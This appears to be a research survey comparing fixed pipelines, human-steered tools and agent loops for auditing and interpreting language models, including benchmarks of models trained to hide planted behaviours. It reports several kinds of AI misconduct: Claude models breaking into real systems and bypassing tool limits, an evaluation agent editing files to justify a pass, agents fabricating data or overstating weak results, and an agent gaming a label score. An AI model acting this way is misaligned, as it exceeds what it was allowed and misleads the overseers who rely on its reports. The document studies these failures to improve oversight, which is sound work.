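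Agents can also miss things when they search records of past model behaviour rather than provoke new behaviour. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had identified them after scanning roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan relied on an agentic search, which missed a set of transcripts where Claude also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

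Researchers have started to measure how well agents do this work. *How good are slop-vestigators?* describes a benchmark in which models start from the logs of an incident involving OpenAI's agents and try to reproduce a human investigation. The investigation's 38 core findings serve as the answer key, so the graders, at least, again don't have to decide what is worth reporting.

Cases that arise in real use can be hard to anticipate in a seed instruction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and using URL-shortening services to get around limits on a web-fetching tool. Anthropic considers these much less serious than the break-ins.

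In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the break-ins. It kept the estimate at "low" three weeks later in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

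## Whether the gains come from evidence, volume or adaptive steps

Anthropic's investigator succeeded in 13% of single runs, but in 42% when an outer agent pooled many reports. The individual runs had not become any better at following up a result. There were simply more of them. An auditing system can improve for at least three reasons:

- It gets better evidence, such as information from the target's activations as well as its replies.
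- It gets more samples, meaning more replies of the same kind or replies to more varied prompts.
- It takes adaptive steps, choosing the next experiment based on the results so far.

Only the last of these calls for an adaptive loop. Let $P(E, n, a)$ be the success rate with evidence of kind $E$ and $n$ samples, where $a$ is 1 if later samples can depend on earlier ones and 0 if someone fixes them all in advance. The value of adapting is then

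$$P(E, n, 1) - P(E, n, 0)$$

with the same evidence and the same number of samples on both sides. Two large studies varied the evidence and the number of samples. Neither measured this difference directly, but both give some idea of how much the other two sources contribute.

### Reading what fine-tuning changed

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, published in October 2025, Minder and colleagues asked an agent to work out what 33 models had learned from fine-tuning. Twenty of the models had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as bad instructions for baking cakes. Six were fine-tuned on harmful advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Another six had learned a word game of giving hints about a secret word without saying it. The last had learned a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers.

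The agent never saw the training data. A program prepared its evidence as follows:

1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned one on 10,000 ordinary web texts, and record the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens.
2. Subtract one from the other and average over all the texts. For token position $j$, this gives

$$\bar\delta_j = \text{average of } \left(h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\right)$$

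3. Translate each average difference into tokens, using the logit lens and a related method called Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the difference into a prompt made of repeated tokens and records which token the model predicts next.
4. Add a scaled-up version of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 everyday prompts.

The differences revealed what the models had been fine-tuned on, even though the web texts were unrelated to it. Given a prompt for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered cat model produced "a cozy cat coffee". For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, Patchscope's top tokens included "stocks", "options" and "investments".

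The agent, GPT-5, received these results and could also send prompts to both models. For comparison, other agents received only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts. A second language model graded each agent's conclusion from 1 to 5. For example, recognising that the topic was cake baking earned a 2, while higher grades required identifying specific false facts, such as the wrong oven temperature.

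| Evidence from activations | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| No | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent named the broad objective of 27 models when it had the evidence but no prompts, compared with only 13 when it had no evidence but could send 50 prompts and change course after each one. Good evidence therefore helped far more than a large number of adaptive steps. Similarly, in FIND, ten good examples helped GPT-4 more on some functions than being able to run experiments did.

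Allowing five prompts as well added three models at the broad level and two at the more specific level. This gain could come from the extra samples or from the ability to adapt, because no agent had to send five prompts fixed in advance. The instructions encouraged agents with small budgets to ask one question at a time and think in between.

Minder and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the grades to separate the effects of several factors. Access to the evidence had the largest positive effect. More prompts helped too, but replacing GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro made no clear difference.

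### Narrow training makes the evidence unusually good

If every training document is about cake, a model can reduce its training error by representing cake all the time, even at the start of an unrelated web page. To test this explanation, Minder and colleagues removed the change along the direction $\bar\delta$ and left the rest of the fine-tuning in place:

$$\tilde h = h^{\text{tuned}} + \mathbf{P}\left(h^{\text{original}} - h^{\text{tuned}}\right)$$

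Here $\mathbf{P}$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along $\bar\delta$. All three models tested became worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text, as one would expect if the models had overfitted.

Mixing ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the signal. Adding just 4,000 web texts to 40,000 fine-tuning documents weakened it considerably, and when the researchers added 40,000, no agent averaged above grade 2. Some models also learned the false facts less well, so part of the signal may have disappeared because there was less to find. But general chat training, which covers many subjects, also left little or no trace.

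The 82% therefore measures what one pass can achieve with exceptionally good evidence, not how often one pass would reveal an unwanted objective in a released model. Extensive training on other subjects could hide a narrow objective if it came afterwards. When the researchers compared fine-tuned chat models with their versions from before chat training, the agents still did about as well, because the narrow fine-tuning had come last.

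### More prompts for the same agent

AuditBench varies the tools while keeping the investigator the same. Its 56 target models combine 14 behaviours with two ways of teaching each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. The behaviours include always flattering the user, subtly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests, and giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback.

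Half the targets learned their behaviour from chat transcripts, and half from 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. To stop the targets from confessing, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some to imitate replies with the confessions edited out. They trained the others with KTO, which also penalises the original confessions and makes a target harder to audit.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. Every version could chat with the target, and most had one other tool. A run succeeded if any of the investigator's ten guesses described the planted behaviour.

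| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion, operated by the agent | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |

Prefilling supplies the opening words of the target's reply. In user sampling, the target writes the user's next message, and in text completion it continues raw text. The automated versions are AuditBench's batch tools, in which another copy of Haiku writes varied prompts. Each success rate is based on 896 runs, so differences of a percentage point or two could easily be due to chance.

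The plain and automated tools provide the same kind of access to the target, and the same language model writes the prompts, so the gain of about 17 to 23 points must come mostly from volume and variety. The plain tools offer more opportunities to adapt, because the agent can read each reply before writing the next prompt. But Haiku did not use those opportunities well enough to match the results it got by requesting a batch of prompts from another copy of itself.

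The comparison isn't entirely fair to the plain tools. Prompts the investigator writes itself use up part of its token budget, but prompts from the other copy don't. The scoring also favours breadth, since an agent with ten guesses benefits from touching on many subjects and loses little by not pursuing one thoroughly.

Volume also helped much more on document-trained targets than on transcript-trained ones. With automated text completion, the agent succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs in the two document-trained groups. Since all four groups are the same size, the overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of about 31% in the two transcript-trained groups. Continuing raw text resembles what the document-trained targets did during training, so a large batch of continuations is likely to include pieces of those documents. On transcript-trained targets with KTO, no tool improved on ordinary chat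 by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 tools made the agent less successful.

These figures come from a revised version of the study. In March 2026, Sheshadri and colleagues had reported about 37% for the agent with only chat. They later had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for behaviour nobody had planted, which showed that some targets kept writing after their own reply and made up the user's next message. The cause was an error in the KTO data, where on average 11.2% of the training pairs had a user's message as the reply to imitate. They corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments, and the automated tools still performed best.

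### A clue that calls for a follow-up

Volume and adaptation can work together, as they did with the target that gives Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. Ordinary conversation rarely reveals this behaviour, because few prompts mention where the user works. Automated user sampling had the target write messages as a user, and some of the invented users said they were from Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated users from different AI companies and saw the favouritism. The investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on a document-trained version of the target and 14 of 16 on a transcript-trained one.

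The investigator found the clue in the batch and then chose the follow-up. A fixed pipeline could have compared employers from the start only if its designer had thought they might matter. This example supports adaptive steps better than the average success rates do, although it covers only one of the 14 behaviours.

Researchers could test how often such follow-ups matter by comparing the guesses from two setups. In one, Haiku would read a large batch of answers to prompts fixed in advance. In the other, an investigator would get the same number of answers in several batches and choose a new direction after each. AuditBench includes something similar. To develop tools quickly, its researchers put a tool's results into a single prompt and had Haiku make ten guesses in one pass. But those results came from different, often narrower inputs than the investigator's. For text completion, all 50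 results were continuations of the word "Dear".

### Why a good tool may not help an agent

The one-pass tests were still informative, because some tools did well in them without making the investigator more successful. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three explanations for it.

Agents may not use the tool enough. Sheshadri and colleagues noted in their March post that agents often ignored plain text completion altogether, and tended to try a useful tool only five to ten times before returning to ordinary conversation. On the document-trained behaviours that automated text completion reliably revealed, agents with the plain version succeeded in only about 15% of runs. The agents may have held back partly because their instructions warn against using turns on a tool just because it is available.

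A tool can also produce false leads. One version of the investigator could read summaries of 50 conversations that Petri had already held with the target, and its success rate fell to 30.9%. The summaries helped it notice targets that defer to users who are wrong, which it found in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for the agent with only chat. But it found the target that cares strongly about animal welfare in 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 for the chat-only agent. Agents that read the summaries questioned the target about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri's standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which has little to do with the planted behaviours.

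Steering the target towards honesty was even worse, with a success rate of 22.3%. The steered target often confessed to misalignment it did not have, and the investigator then looked for that misalignment. In both cases the investigator adapted to what it had read, but that evidence was misleading.

The third explanation is that an agent can have good evidence and still not form the right hypothesis. One target hard-codes answers to programming tests and presents them as real solutions. Sparse autoencoder features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but agents followed up with general questions about puzzles and code. Another target becomes more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for sycophancy.

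Ordinary code can help with the first two problems, for example by running the tool automatically and filtering its output. The step from a list of programming features to the idea of faked test results is harder to specify in advance. But the one-pass version has to make the same inference, so an agent has the advantage only if it uses its next experiment to check a tentative guess.

### Training a model to read activations

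An investigator can replace several steps of an investigation with a single question to a model trained to read activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to answer questions about another model's activations in plain English. For example, a user can give the oracle activations from a model playing the secret-word game and ask what the word is.

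The oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a placeholder for each activation and the question. At each placeholder, a program adds the activation $v$ to the oracle's own activation $h$ in an early layer:

$$h' = h + \|h\|\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

This rescales $v$ to the length of $h$. For instance, if $v$ has length 250 and $h$ has length 10, the program shrinks $v$ to length 10 before adding it. The oracle can therefore read activations from different layers, or differences between two models, without separate adjustment.

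Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three kinds. Some asked about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions such as whether a review was positive, and some required the oracle to predict the text just before or after the activations. Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 GPU-hours, on a more powerful card, for a 70-billion-parameter one. Although none of the examples used activations from a fine-tuned model, the oracle can examine fine-tuned versions of the same model without further training.

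The researchers compared the oracles with earlier methods that took one to four steps and that people had tuned by hand for each task. In the secret-word game, the oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. When the secret was an encoded instruction in the prompt, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle needed only one question, but the researchers had written two versions of that question for each task and chosen the better one on separate validation prompts. Simple black-box prompting did better than the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tasks.

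These gains come from better evidence, since the user doesn't adapt anything between steps. However, at 21% accuracy, the oracle missed the secret word about four times out of five, and even a correct answer doesn't show whether the target acts on that information.

The oracle also worked as part of an agent. The researchers gave it activation differences in the auditing setup of Minder and colleagues, using six models trained on equal amounts of harmful advice and ordinary chat data. The oracle matched the earlier method, which needed about 100 trial runs to tune its steering strength. In one case, it identified risky financial advice from activations on a harmless prompt. This suggests that a model trained to read activations can still find some signal when the training data is less narrow, although these six models differ from those in the original mixing experiment.

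In AuditBench, oracles were among the most useful white-box tools. One target was trained on documents to oppose AI regulation and was also given the milder training against confession. On this target, Haiku succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with the oracle, eight with the sparse autoencoder and one with only chat. But it succeeded in 15 with automated prefilling and 15 with automated text completion, neither of which has access to activations. For this behaviour, a large number of ordinary samples made up for the lack of internal evidence.

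AuditBench also did not let the agent ask the oracle follow-up questions, which may be an oracle's main advantage for an agent. Its tool takes no settings. It asks the oracle the same standard question five times at every token of 50 fixed prompts and returns a filtered list of answers. If the agent could ask its own questions, it might do better, or it might pursue the oracle's mistakes as it did the false confessions.

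Like SAEVerbalizer, an oracle does most of its work in training, which reduces what an agent has to do later.

### Comparing two models without an investigation

Anyone who has the original model can also look for a planted behaviour by comparing that model with the fine-tuned one. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two such methods on AuditBench, and neither needs an agent to choose experiments.

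The white-box method starts from the change in each weight matrix. Any such change is a sum of simple patterns with different strengths:

$$W^{\text{tuned}} - W^{\text{original}} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}$$

The method keeps only the strongest pattern, the one with the largest $\sigma_k$. On document-trained targets, it did substantially better than previous methods, which suggests that fine-tuning had concentrated the new behaviour in one direction. On transcript-trained targets, it did little better than the baseline.

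The black-box method, adversarial decoding, exaggerates differences in what the two models are likely to write. Suppose the logit for "regulation" is 2 in the fine-tuned model and −1 in the original, while the logit for "weather" is 4 in both. Adding twice the difference to the fine-tuned model's logits raises "regulation" to 8 and leaves "weather" at 4, so a word that would rarely appear becomes the more likely of the two. Adversarial decoding performed as well as the white-box method. It also works without the original model if a model with safety instructions in its prompt serves as the reference.

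Kempf and colleagues (2026) argue for simpler model comparisons in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*. Sheshadri and colleagues used Kempf and colleagues' black-box method, together with the activation differences of Minder and colleagues, to check three of the retrained AuditBench models for side effects. They found that the models sometimes invented facts, such as PRISM-4's parameter count, and went off on tangents. Nobody had planted these habits, so comparing models can reveal more than the behaviour an auditor is looking for.

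Such comparisons are a hard baseline for auditing agents to beat because they produce relevant evidence before anyone has a hypothesis. They also suit AuditBench, where the planted behaviour accounts for much of the difference between the two models. But a company's released model differs from its original in thousands of intended ways, so an auditor would have to decide which differences matter.

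### Stronger investigators

Haiku's failures may reflect its own limits more than those of agents in general. A more capable model would probably use a promising tool more often, recognise a false confession and connect programming problems with faked test results. Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the choice of scaffold may matter less as agents improve.

There is little evidence on how a more capable agent would change these results. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about equally well in the study by Minder and colleagues, but both are strong models, so we can't learn much from comparing them about the effect of a large increase in capability. A weaker version of GPT-5 depended even more on the evidence from activations, which is consistent with capable agents partly making up for poor evidence. Still, GPT-5 itself reached grade 2 on only 39% of the models when it had 50 prompts and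 no evidence from activations.

Better judgement also can't make up for evidence that never appears. In the hardest AuditBench group, none of the tools helped Haiku much. A stronger investigator might think of prompts that bring out the behaviour, or the target might behave normally whatever the investigator tries. Finding out which is true would require running stronger investigators on the same targets.

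If stronger agents closed the gap between plain and automated tools, the gain could still come from volume, for example if an agent wrote 100 varied prompts at once. A stronger model would also be better at reading a fixed batch in one pass. To find out whether adapting had become more valuable, researchers would have to test the same model both on a fixed batch and with the freedom to adapt each step, using the same evidence and the same number of samples.

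## Fixed pipelines, human-steered tools and agent loops compared

With a human-steered tool, a person chooses a question, software produces an answer, and the person reads it before choosing the next question. In an agent loop, a language model makes those choices, while a fixed pipeline follows steps set before the run.

### Four sessions

Monitor, an interface from the non-profit research lab Transluce, shows which neurons in a Llama model are active during a conversation. Each neuron has a label that a language model wrote in advance. Steinhardt, in *Scalably Understanding AI with AI*, rates these labels as equal to human ones or slightly better. In a comment on *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the lab's founders, a user described this session:

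1. The user asked how many r's are in "berry", and Llama answered zero.
2. Monitor grouped the most active neurons into clusters.
3. The user noticed clusters about currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees.
4. The user suppressed those neurons, and Llama correctly answered two.

The explanation is appealing, but the steps don't include a control, such as suppressing unrelated neurons. Perhaps any disturbance would have changed Llama's answer.

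Neuronpedia's circuit tracer draws an attribution graph, which shows the features active on one prompt and an estimate of how much each contributes to later features and to the next token. A user types a prompt and gets a graph a few seconds later, according to *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025). The user then picks out the features that seem to matter, groups similar ones and tests the groups by steering. Anthropic (2025), which released the method as open-source software, says the graphs only partially reveal the steps a model took.

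Lin (2025) demonstrates this in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* with the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The hypothesis is that the model gets from Dallas to Texas, then combines Texas with "capital". Suppressing the "capital" group changed the answer to "Texas", and suppressing the "Texas" group changed it to "Albany", the capital of New York. Adding a California feature changed it to "Sacramento". The California test is the most convincing because the hypothesis predicts that exact answer, whereas many kinds of damage could stop the model from answering "Austin". Lin regards the suppression results as fairly strong evidence but not proof.

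The user still relies on one-pass labels to decide which features to examine. An older labelling method described one feature as "citation numbers", although the token after its strongest activations was always "8". A newer method labels it "say 8". Someone investigating why a model had written an 8 could easily have skipped this feature because of its older label.

Software can also do the grouping. The pipeline in *LLMs can annotate attribution graphs* found a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, in 97 of 100 prompts about capitals. It then annotated 200 graphs of Wikipedia text, and a language model flagged the ones worth human review.

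Transluce's other tool, Docent, analyses agent transcripts rather than activations. *Analyzing long agent transcripts* notes that a single transcript can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Few people will read many transcripts of that length. Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) describes a search for cheating on SWE-rebench, a benchmark of recent software changes. The researchers told Claude Code what they wanted, and it wrote a plan to select 200 successful runs with a database query and then have GPT-5.5 judge each transcript against a written definition of cheating. Docent shows the query and GPT-5.5's instructions before GPT-5.5 reads anything, so a person can correct them. The researchers found cases of cheating in about 15 minutes.

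The plan is a fixed pipeline, with one language-model call per transcript. The person steers by approving the plan, reading the results and asking for another step. Docent reuses stored results for any step that hasn't changed. But Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains how to turn on automatic approval, which lets a plan run before anyone has read it.

Docent also helped explain why GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the newer model scored lower because it ran out of time in 49% of runs, compared with 29% for the older one, although it would have seemed less capable from the scores alone.

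### A coding agent in a notebook

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, hand more of the work to an agent. The company's *You and Your Research Agent* describes Scribe, an agent that runs code in a Jupyter notebook, which keeps code, results and notes in one document. The target model stays loaded in the notebook, so the agent can fix a mistake by rerunning one block of code instead of the whole program. The researcher can discuss a result with the agent, then let it run a few more blocks before discussing the next one.

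In an early test, researchers gave Scribe example code, the *E. coli* genome, the genomics model Evo 2 and a sparse autoencoder, and asked it to find interesting features related to known biological concepts. One feature it found was active on regions containing ribosomal RNA. Researchers from Goodfire and the Arc Institute had already reported the same feature in a preprint. The match suggests that the analysis worked, although the language model may have read the preprint during training.

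That test was closer to an agent loop than to human steering, because a person supplied only the question and the materials. Goodfire later built a version that runs without supervision. By 2026 Goodfire was also selling its research platform, Silico, for $1,000 a month, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

Goodfire found its agents too optimistic. When an agent couldn't download a dataset, it might generate data showing the trend it expected. Agents also described weak results as "meaningful signal" and accepted 100% accuracy that was caused by a bug. Goodfire now uses critic agents that review an experiment afterwards or interrupt it while it runs. In one case, GPT-5 found an error in code that Claude Sonnet 4 had written. People still have to verify the results, which Goodfire considers the main limit on how many experiments its agents can usefully run.

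### The target model as teacher

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) uses "agentic" in a different sense, for methods in which the target model itself helps a person understand it. The definition requires that the model offer help without waiting for the right question, that the explanation develop over several turns, and that the model keep track of what the person knows while the person learns how the model works. The paper contrasts this with traditional "inspective" methods, in which researchers study the model's internals. HYVE and AuditBench's investigator are not agentic in this sense, however freely they choose their experiments, because neither has the target teach anyone.

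In one of their imagined examples, a chess model teaches a grandmaster a concept no human player has. The model finds out what the player understands, sets puzzles slightly beyond that level and adjusts them to the player's answers. Researchers can test whether the player has learned the concept by asking which new positions it applies to.

Kim and colleagues accept three main drawbacks. The method can miss important behaviour that never comes up in the conversation. It also relies on a cooperative model, and a deceptive one could mislead the person. For high-stakes safety work, they therefore recommend inspective methods. Finally, the method is hard to repeat, because two people will ask different things and the model will answer them differently. They call this problem "human-entangled-in-the-loop", because the person's replies are part of the method and researchers can't easily hold them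 constant.

Even an honest model may explain itself poorly, because models often can't accurately report why they behave as they do. Kim and colleagues suggest intervening on the model's activations during the conversation and asking it to explain what changed. A deceptive model would then have to keep its explanations consistent with evidence the researchers can see. They don't report an experiment. Explanations given under intervention would also need checking, since AuditBench's steered target models made false confessions.

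### The same 27 features, explained three ways

*Automating interpretability with agents*, by Parkhamchuk and Payne, compared all three arrangements on features from Gemma 2 2B. The fixed pipeline was Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling library, which produced labels in one pass. The agent could write test texts, steer the model and score its own labels. The human experts used Neuronpedia to test prompts and steer the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the labels for both the pipeline and the agent, and did the scoring.

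| Source of the label | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding score | Average | Features on which it scored best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% | 13 |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% | 13 |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% | 1 |

The human labels may be better than their detection scores suggest. For one feature, the one-pass label, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5% on detection. The human label, which also covered "thus far" and "to date", scored 59%. Anyone applying the human label correctly would accept every passage containing "so far", and few unrelated passages contain the other two phrases. So the longer label probably scored lower because Haiku had trouble applying it.

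Parkhamchuk and Payne think the human labels are better by their own criteria, which include covering edge cases and effects on the output. But the experts wrote their labels to meet those criteria, and there was no independent test of which labels were more accurate. So the comparison shows that a scoring method can penalise careful work, but not whether people or software explain features better.

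The agent's behaviour supports this. In one run it tested four theories over five rounds, then reworded its label 45 times to gain two percentage points. The agent rarely steered the model because steering didn't improve its scores. Yet about 15% of the features made sense mainly through their effect on the output. A simple script that tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result beat both Delphi and the agent, so a fixed pipeline is enough if the goal is a high score.

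### Running the code behind a claim

A reader who sees only the text of an interpretability paper or an agent's report can't tell whether the experiments support its claims. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, which checks claims against code and data. It compares the report with the plan and the code, then reruns the experiments without access to the report so that it can't copy the expected results. It also tests whether the findings hold for another model or new data.

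They tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research. Agents produced 20 of them, half by replicating published work and half by exploring open questions, and people wrote the other ten. In one replication of the IOI circuit, the research agent concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit kept −4.2% of the original logit difference, meaning that on average it slightly favoured the wrong name. Another agent reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that it had used only the first 20 examples; the correlation on the full dataset was 0.72.

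Human reviewers found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the reviewers had missed. The comparison slightly favours MechEvalAgent, because a failure counted if any of its three runs reported it, while only one person reviewed each piece of research. The reviewers, who also co-wrote the study, mostly agreed with MechEvalAgent's judgements after reading them.

MechEvalAgent, which can run the code, agreed with the human reviewers on more than 80% of items, while versions that could only read the report or the code agreed on about 45%. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour to evaluate research by agents and about an hour for research by people, compared with an average of 2.2 hours for human reviewers.

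The 20 failures that only people found often involved interpretation. For example, one report gave a neuron's effect as +0.13 across a set of multilingual tasks, when the figure came from the translation task alone. MechEvalAgent also had to be watched, because in early runs it sometimes edited the researchers' files to justify a pass, despite instructions not to. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same framework, concedes that researchers don't yet have tools for evaluating the evaluation agents.

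### Costs and weaknesses

The table puts typical versions of the three arrangements side by side. Many real systems combine them.

| | Fixed pipeline | Human-steered tool | Agent loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per question | About 0.02 cents to label a feature and 0.6 cents to check the label | Little computing, but minutes or hours of a person's time | $0.39 to $1.70 per feature for Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent; hours of running time for some audits |
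| Coverage | Every feature or transcript, but only for what the designer thought to measure | The few questions a person has time to ask | As many questions as the budget allows |
| Ability to follow surprises | None until someone changes the pipeline | High, if the person notices them | Real but uneven, because agents often stick to an early idea |
| Repeatability | High, apart from random variation in the language model's answers | Low, unless the tool saves every step | Other people can read the logs, but a second run may reach a different answer |
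| Who catches a wrong explanation | A scoring program, which often misses labels that are too broad | The person, who may also have proposed the explanation | The agent, a separate critic or a person who reads the logs |

Human steering doesn't guarantee an independent check. In the "berry" session, the same person proposed the explanation, chose the test and judged the result, just as one language model does all three in HYVE. A critic agent or a second person can provide an independent check in either case.

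### A million features and one suspicious behaviour

Suppose a company has a million-feature autoencoder for its coding model, and users report that the model sometimes claims to have run tests when it hasn't. Investigating this involves several jobs, and no single arrangement suits them all.

**Labelling the library** suits a fixed pipeline. At the 2024 prices above, a million labels cost about $200, and checking them by detection costs about $5,900. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent would cost between $390,000 and $1.7 million. A person who spent ten minutes on each feature would need about 167,000 hours.

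**Finding examples of the behaviour** suits a tool like Docent. A query can find runs in which the output reports that the tests passed but the log contains no test command. A language model can then check the less obvious cases. A person should define the behaviour and read and label some of the transcripts, because the software may not distinguish a false claim from an ambiguous one. Transluce's *Analysis Overview* recommends using these labels to improve the language model's judgements.

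**Narrowing down the features** is mostly a statistical problem. Neuronpedia can search more than 50 million features by their labels or by running text through a model. Searching labels alone is risky. When Parkhamchuk and Payne examined 50 of Delphi's labels, 19 failed at least one of their criteria, and seven of those did not show that the feature mattered for its effect on the output. Comparing activations on honest and false reports doesn't depend on labels.

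FeatureFinder, the discovery half of InterpAgent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, tests whether each feature is more active on one group of prompts than on the others. It corrects for the number of tests and discards small differences. Without the correction, a 1% significance threshold would let through about 10,000 of a million features by chance. A language model then screens the candidates, and in the study's language experiments it kept between 0.2% and 4.0% of them.

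An agent loop makes sense for **explaining the remaining candidates**, because an agent can test whether a feature responds to false claims in particular or to any mention of testing, and write new texts if the first ones don't separate the two. If 40 features are left, Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent would cost $16 to $68 in total, though a larger target model would raise the price.

**Establishing the cause** requires an intervention. Researchers can suppress a candidate feature while the model writes its report and count how often the model still makes the false claim, then do the same with unrelated features. A program can run this experiment hundreds of times, but a person should choose which explanation to test and what would count against it, since the company may retrain the model based on the result. An agent like MechEvalAgent can then rerun the analysis from the original data.

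It's also possible that none of the million features represents the behaviour. An agent that has to find the responsible feature may return one anyway, given the optimism Goodfire describes, whereas a person can question the assignment and look elsewhere.

### What people add and what they cost

People have information that an agent lacks. Goodfire points out that much of a research project's context is in chat messages, abandoned ideas and conversations that nobody has written up for the agent. Experienced researchers also know roughly when to accept a negative result and when to be suspicious of a good one. Goodfire says it can't reduce these skills to instructions.

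But people's knowledge has gaps too. Evo 2 behaves differently on the sequences TAA, TAG and TGA. A machine-learning specialist steering the analysis might not know enough biology to ask about them, while a language model can identify them as the three stop codons, which mark where a protein ends.

People also become attached to their first ideas. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* warns that it is "really, really easy to fool yourself when doing research" and recommends testing findings on an objective task. The human auditors' mistakes in the sandbagging games showed that more time doesn't necessarily help. Goodfire sometimes has several agents work on the same open question, which at least produces competing explanations. If the agents agree, their agreement counts as a replication, although agents built on the same language model may share a mistake.

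Time is the harder limit. If an agent finishes ten experiments overnight and a person needs 2.2 hours to check each one, the checking takes 22 hours. Letting an automated checker pass most results would save much of that time, but Bai and colleagues' checker missed 20 of the 87 failures that people found. A person who reads only the flagged results won't see these missed failures, so some of the checking time should go to a random sample of results that passed.

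## Bounded investigation and open-ended goals

People who check only a sample of an agent's results are trusting that it kept to its task in the rest. Someone else sets a bounded agent's question, tools, budget and stopping rule, which makes it easier to keep on task. An open-ended agent can choose its own aims or extend the ones it was given.

Whether an investigation is bounded or open-ended depends on whether the agent can change its limits, not on how much it can choose within them. Haklay and colleagues' agent, for example, decides when to stop, but it is still bounded because its scaffold allows this.

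A question can also be called open-ended, meaning that it has no fixed test for a good answer. A bounded agent can work on such a question. For example, someone could give an agent a week to find out why a model refuses some harmless requests, and then switch the agent off.

Nearly all interpretability and auditing agents are bounded, since someone else assigns each one the feature, component or model it investigates. A program enforces some of their limits, such as the token budget in AuditBench. Other limits are only instructions, and MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the researchers' files despite being told not to.

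### Three borderline cases

An agent told to find anything concerning, like Anthropic's red-teaming agent, has to decide what counts as concerning, so two agents with the same instruction may investigate different things. Such an agent is still bounded if a person supplies the model and the budget and receives the report. It would become open-ended if it could act on its own judgment of what is concerning, for instance by abandoning the assigned model to investigate the company's training data because that seemed more worrying.

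An agent that builds its own tools is harder to classify. HYVE, for example, writes its own experiments in Python. Whether a tool lets the agent affect something new matters more than who wrote it. A script that runs 500 patching experiments saves time on work the agent could already do, while a script that obtains a password or reaches another computer gives the agent abilities that nobody granted.

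An agent that repairs the problems it finds can do more lasting damage than one that only investigates. Activation patching leaves the target model unchanged after the experiment, whereas retraining produces a model that people may go on to use. The agent is still bounded if someone else names the fault and decides whether to accept the repair. If the agent also decides which of the model's behaviors are faults, it is in effect deciding how the model should behave, even if it stays within its budget.

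### Research as a collection of services

Much research may not require agents with aims of their own. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes research and development as a set of tasks that AI systems can take over piece by piece, as services. The discussion forum LessWrong defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time.

Drexler's main example is translation. A translation system turns one text into another and is then finished. It would translate better if it knew more history, psychology and engineering, but training it for quality and efficiency would direct all that knowledge to the text at hand. A system can therefore have great knowledge and intelligence without having plans for the future. Developing the translation system is also a bounded task, which other services can perform. AI technology as a whole could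 improve quickly this way without any single agent that rewrites itself.

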